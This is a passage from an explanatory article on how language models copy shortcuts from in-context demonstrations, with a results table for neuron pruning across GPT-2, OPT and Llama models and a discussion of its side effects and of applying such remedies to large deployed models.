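| GPT2-Small, lower-case letters to capitals | 1 | 24% | 53% |
| GPT2-Small, antonyms | 1 | 6% | 19% |
| OPT-1.3B, capital letters to lower case | 2 | 24% | 83% |
| OPT-1.3B, countries to their capital cities | 2 | 38% | 40% |
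| Llama 3 8B, verb forms and plurals | 1 | 68% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B, verb forms and plurals | 4 | 89% | 90% |
| Llama 2 7B, sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 2 | 88.1% | 89.8% |
| Llama 2 7B, sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 4 | 92.0% | 92.2% |

Pruning the same number of randomly chosen neurons brought little or no gain in most cases, so the choice of neurons matters. Performance improved less on tasks that depend on knowledge, such as naming capital cities, than on tasks with a simple rule, probably because pruning can't add facts the model lacks.

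Ali and colleagues describe the side effects as minimal, and MMLU scores mostly changed by less than a point. But perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 12% in Llama 3 8B, from 5.18 to 5.82, compared with less than 2% in most of the other models. Llama 3 8B was the largest and newest model tested, and it had the largest increase in perplexity but only a modest gain.

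It is also unclear how much pruning would help with a shortcut like length. When a prompt contains both a positive and a negative review, every wrong label is an answer from the demonstrations, so every error counts as copying, whatever caused it. But a model that labels a short positive review 0 because the short reviews in the prompt were labeled 0 may have applied a rule rather than copied an answer. Yan and colleagues propose that models pick up triggers by repeating token pairs from the prompt. If so, pruning might weaken that tendency, but Ali and colleagues didn't test this by planting a trigger or any other spurious feature.

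### Applying these methods to large language models

Harutyunyan and colleagues tested versions of their transformer with up to 120 million parameters, and Ali and colleagues tested models with up to 8 billion. Neither study shows whether large deployed models fail in the same ways or whether the same remedies would work on them.

Shuffling would be hard to transfer to a language model. The order of the numbers in an embedding is arbitrary as long as it is the same for every picture, but the order of the words in a review affects its meaning. A general language model has also already learned many tasks in its weights, and users usually want it to draw on them. Training a language model could in principle include balanced queries, with a different spurious feature in each prompt, but the failure on Waterbirds-severe suggests the features would have to vary widely in kind and strength.

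Pruning is easier to try on an existing model, but it requires access to the weights. People who use a model through a company's interface can't change its weights or its training, so they can only work with the prompt, for example by adding conflict examples or clearer instructions.
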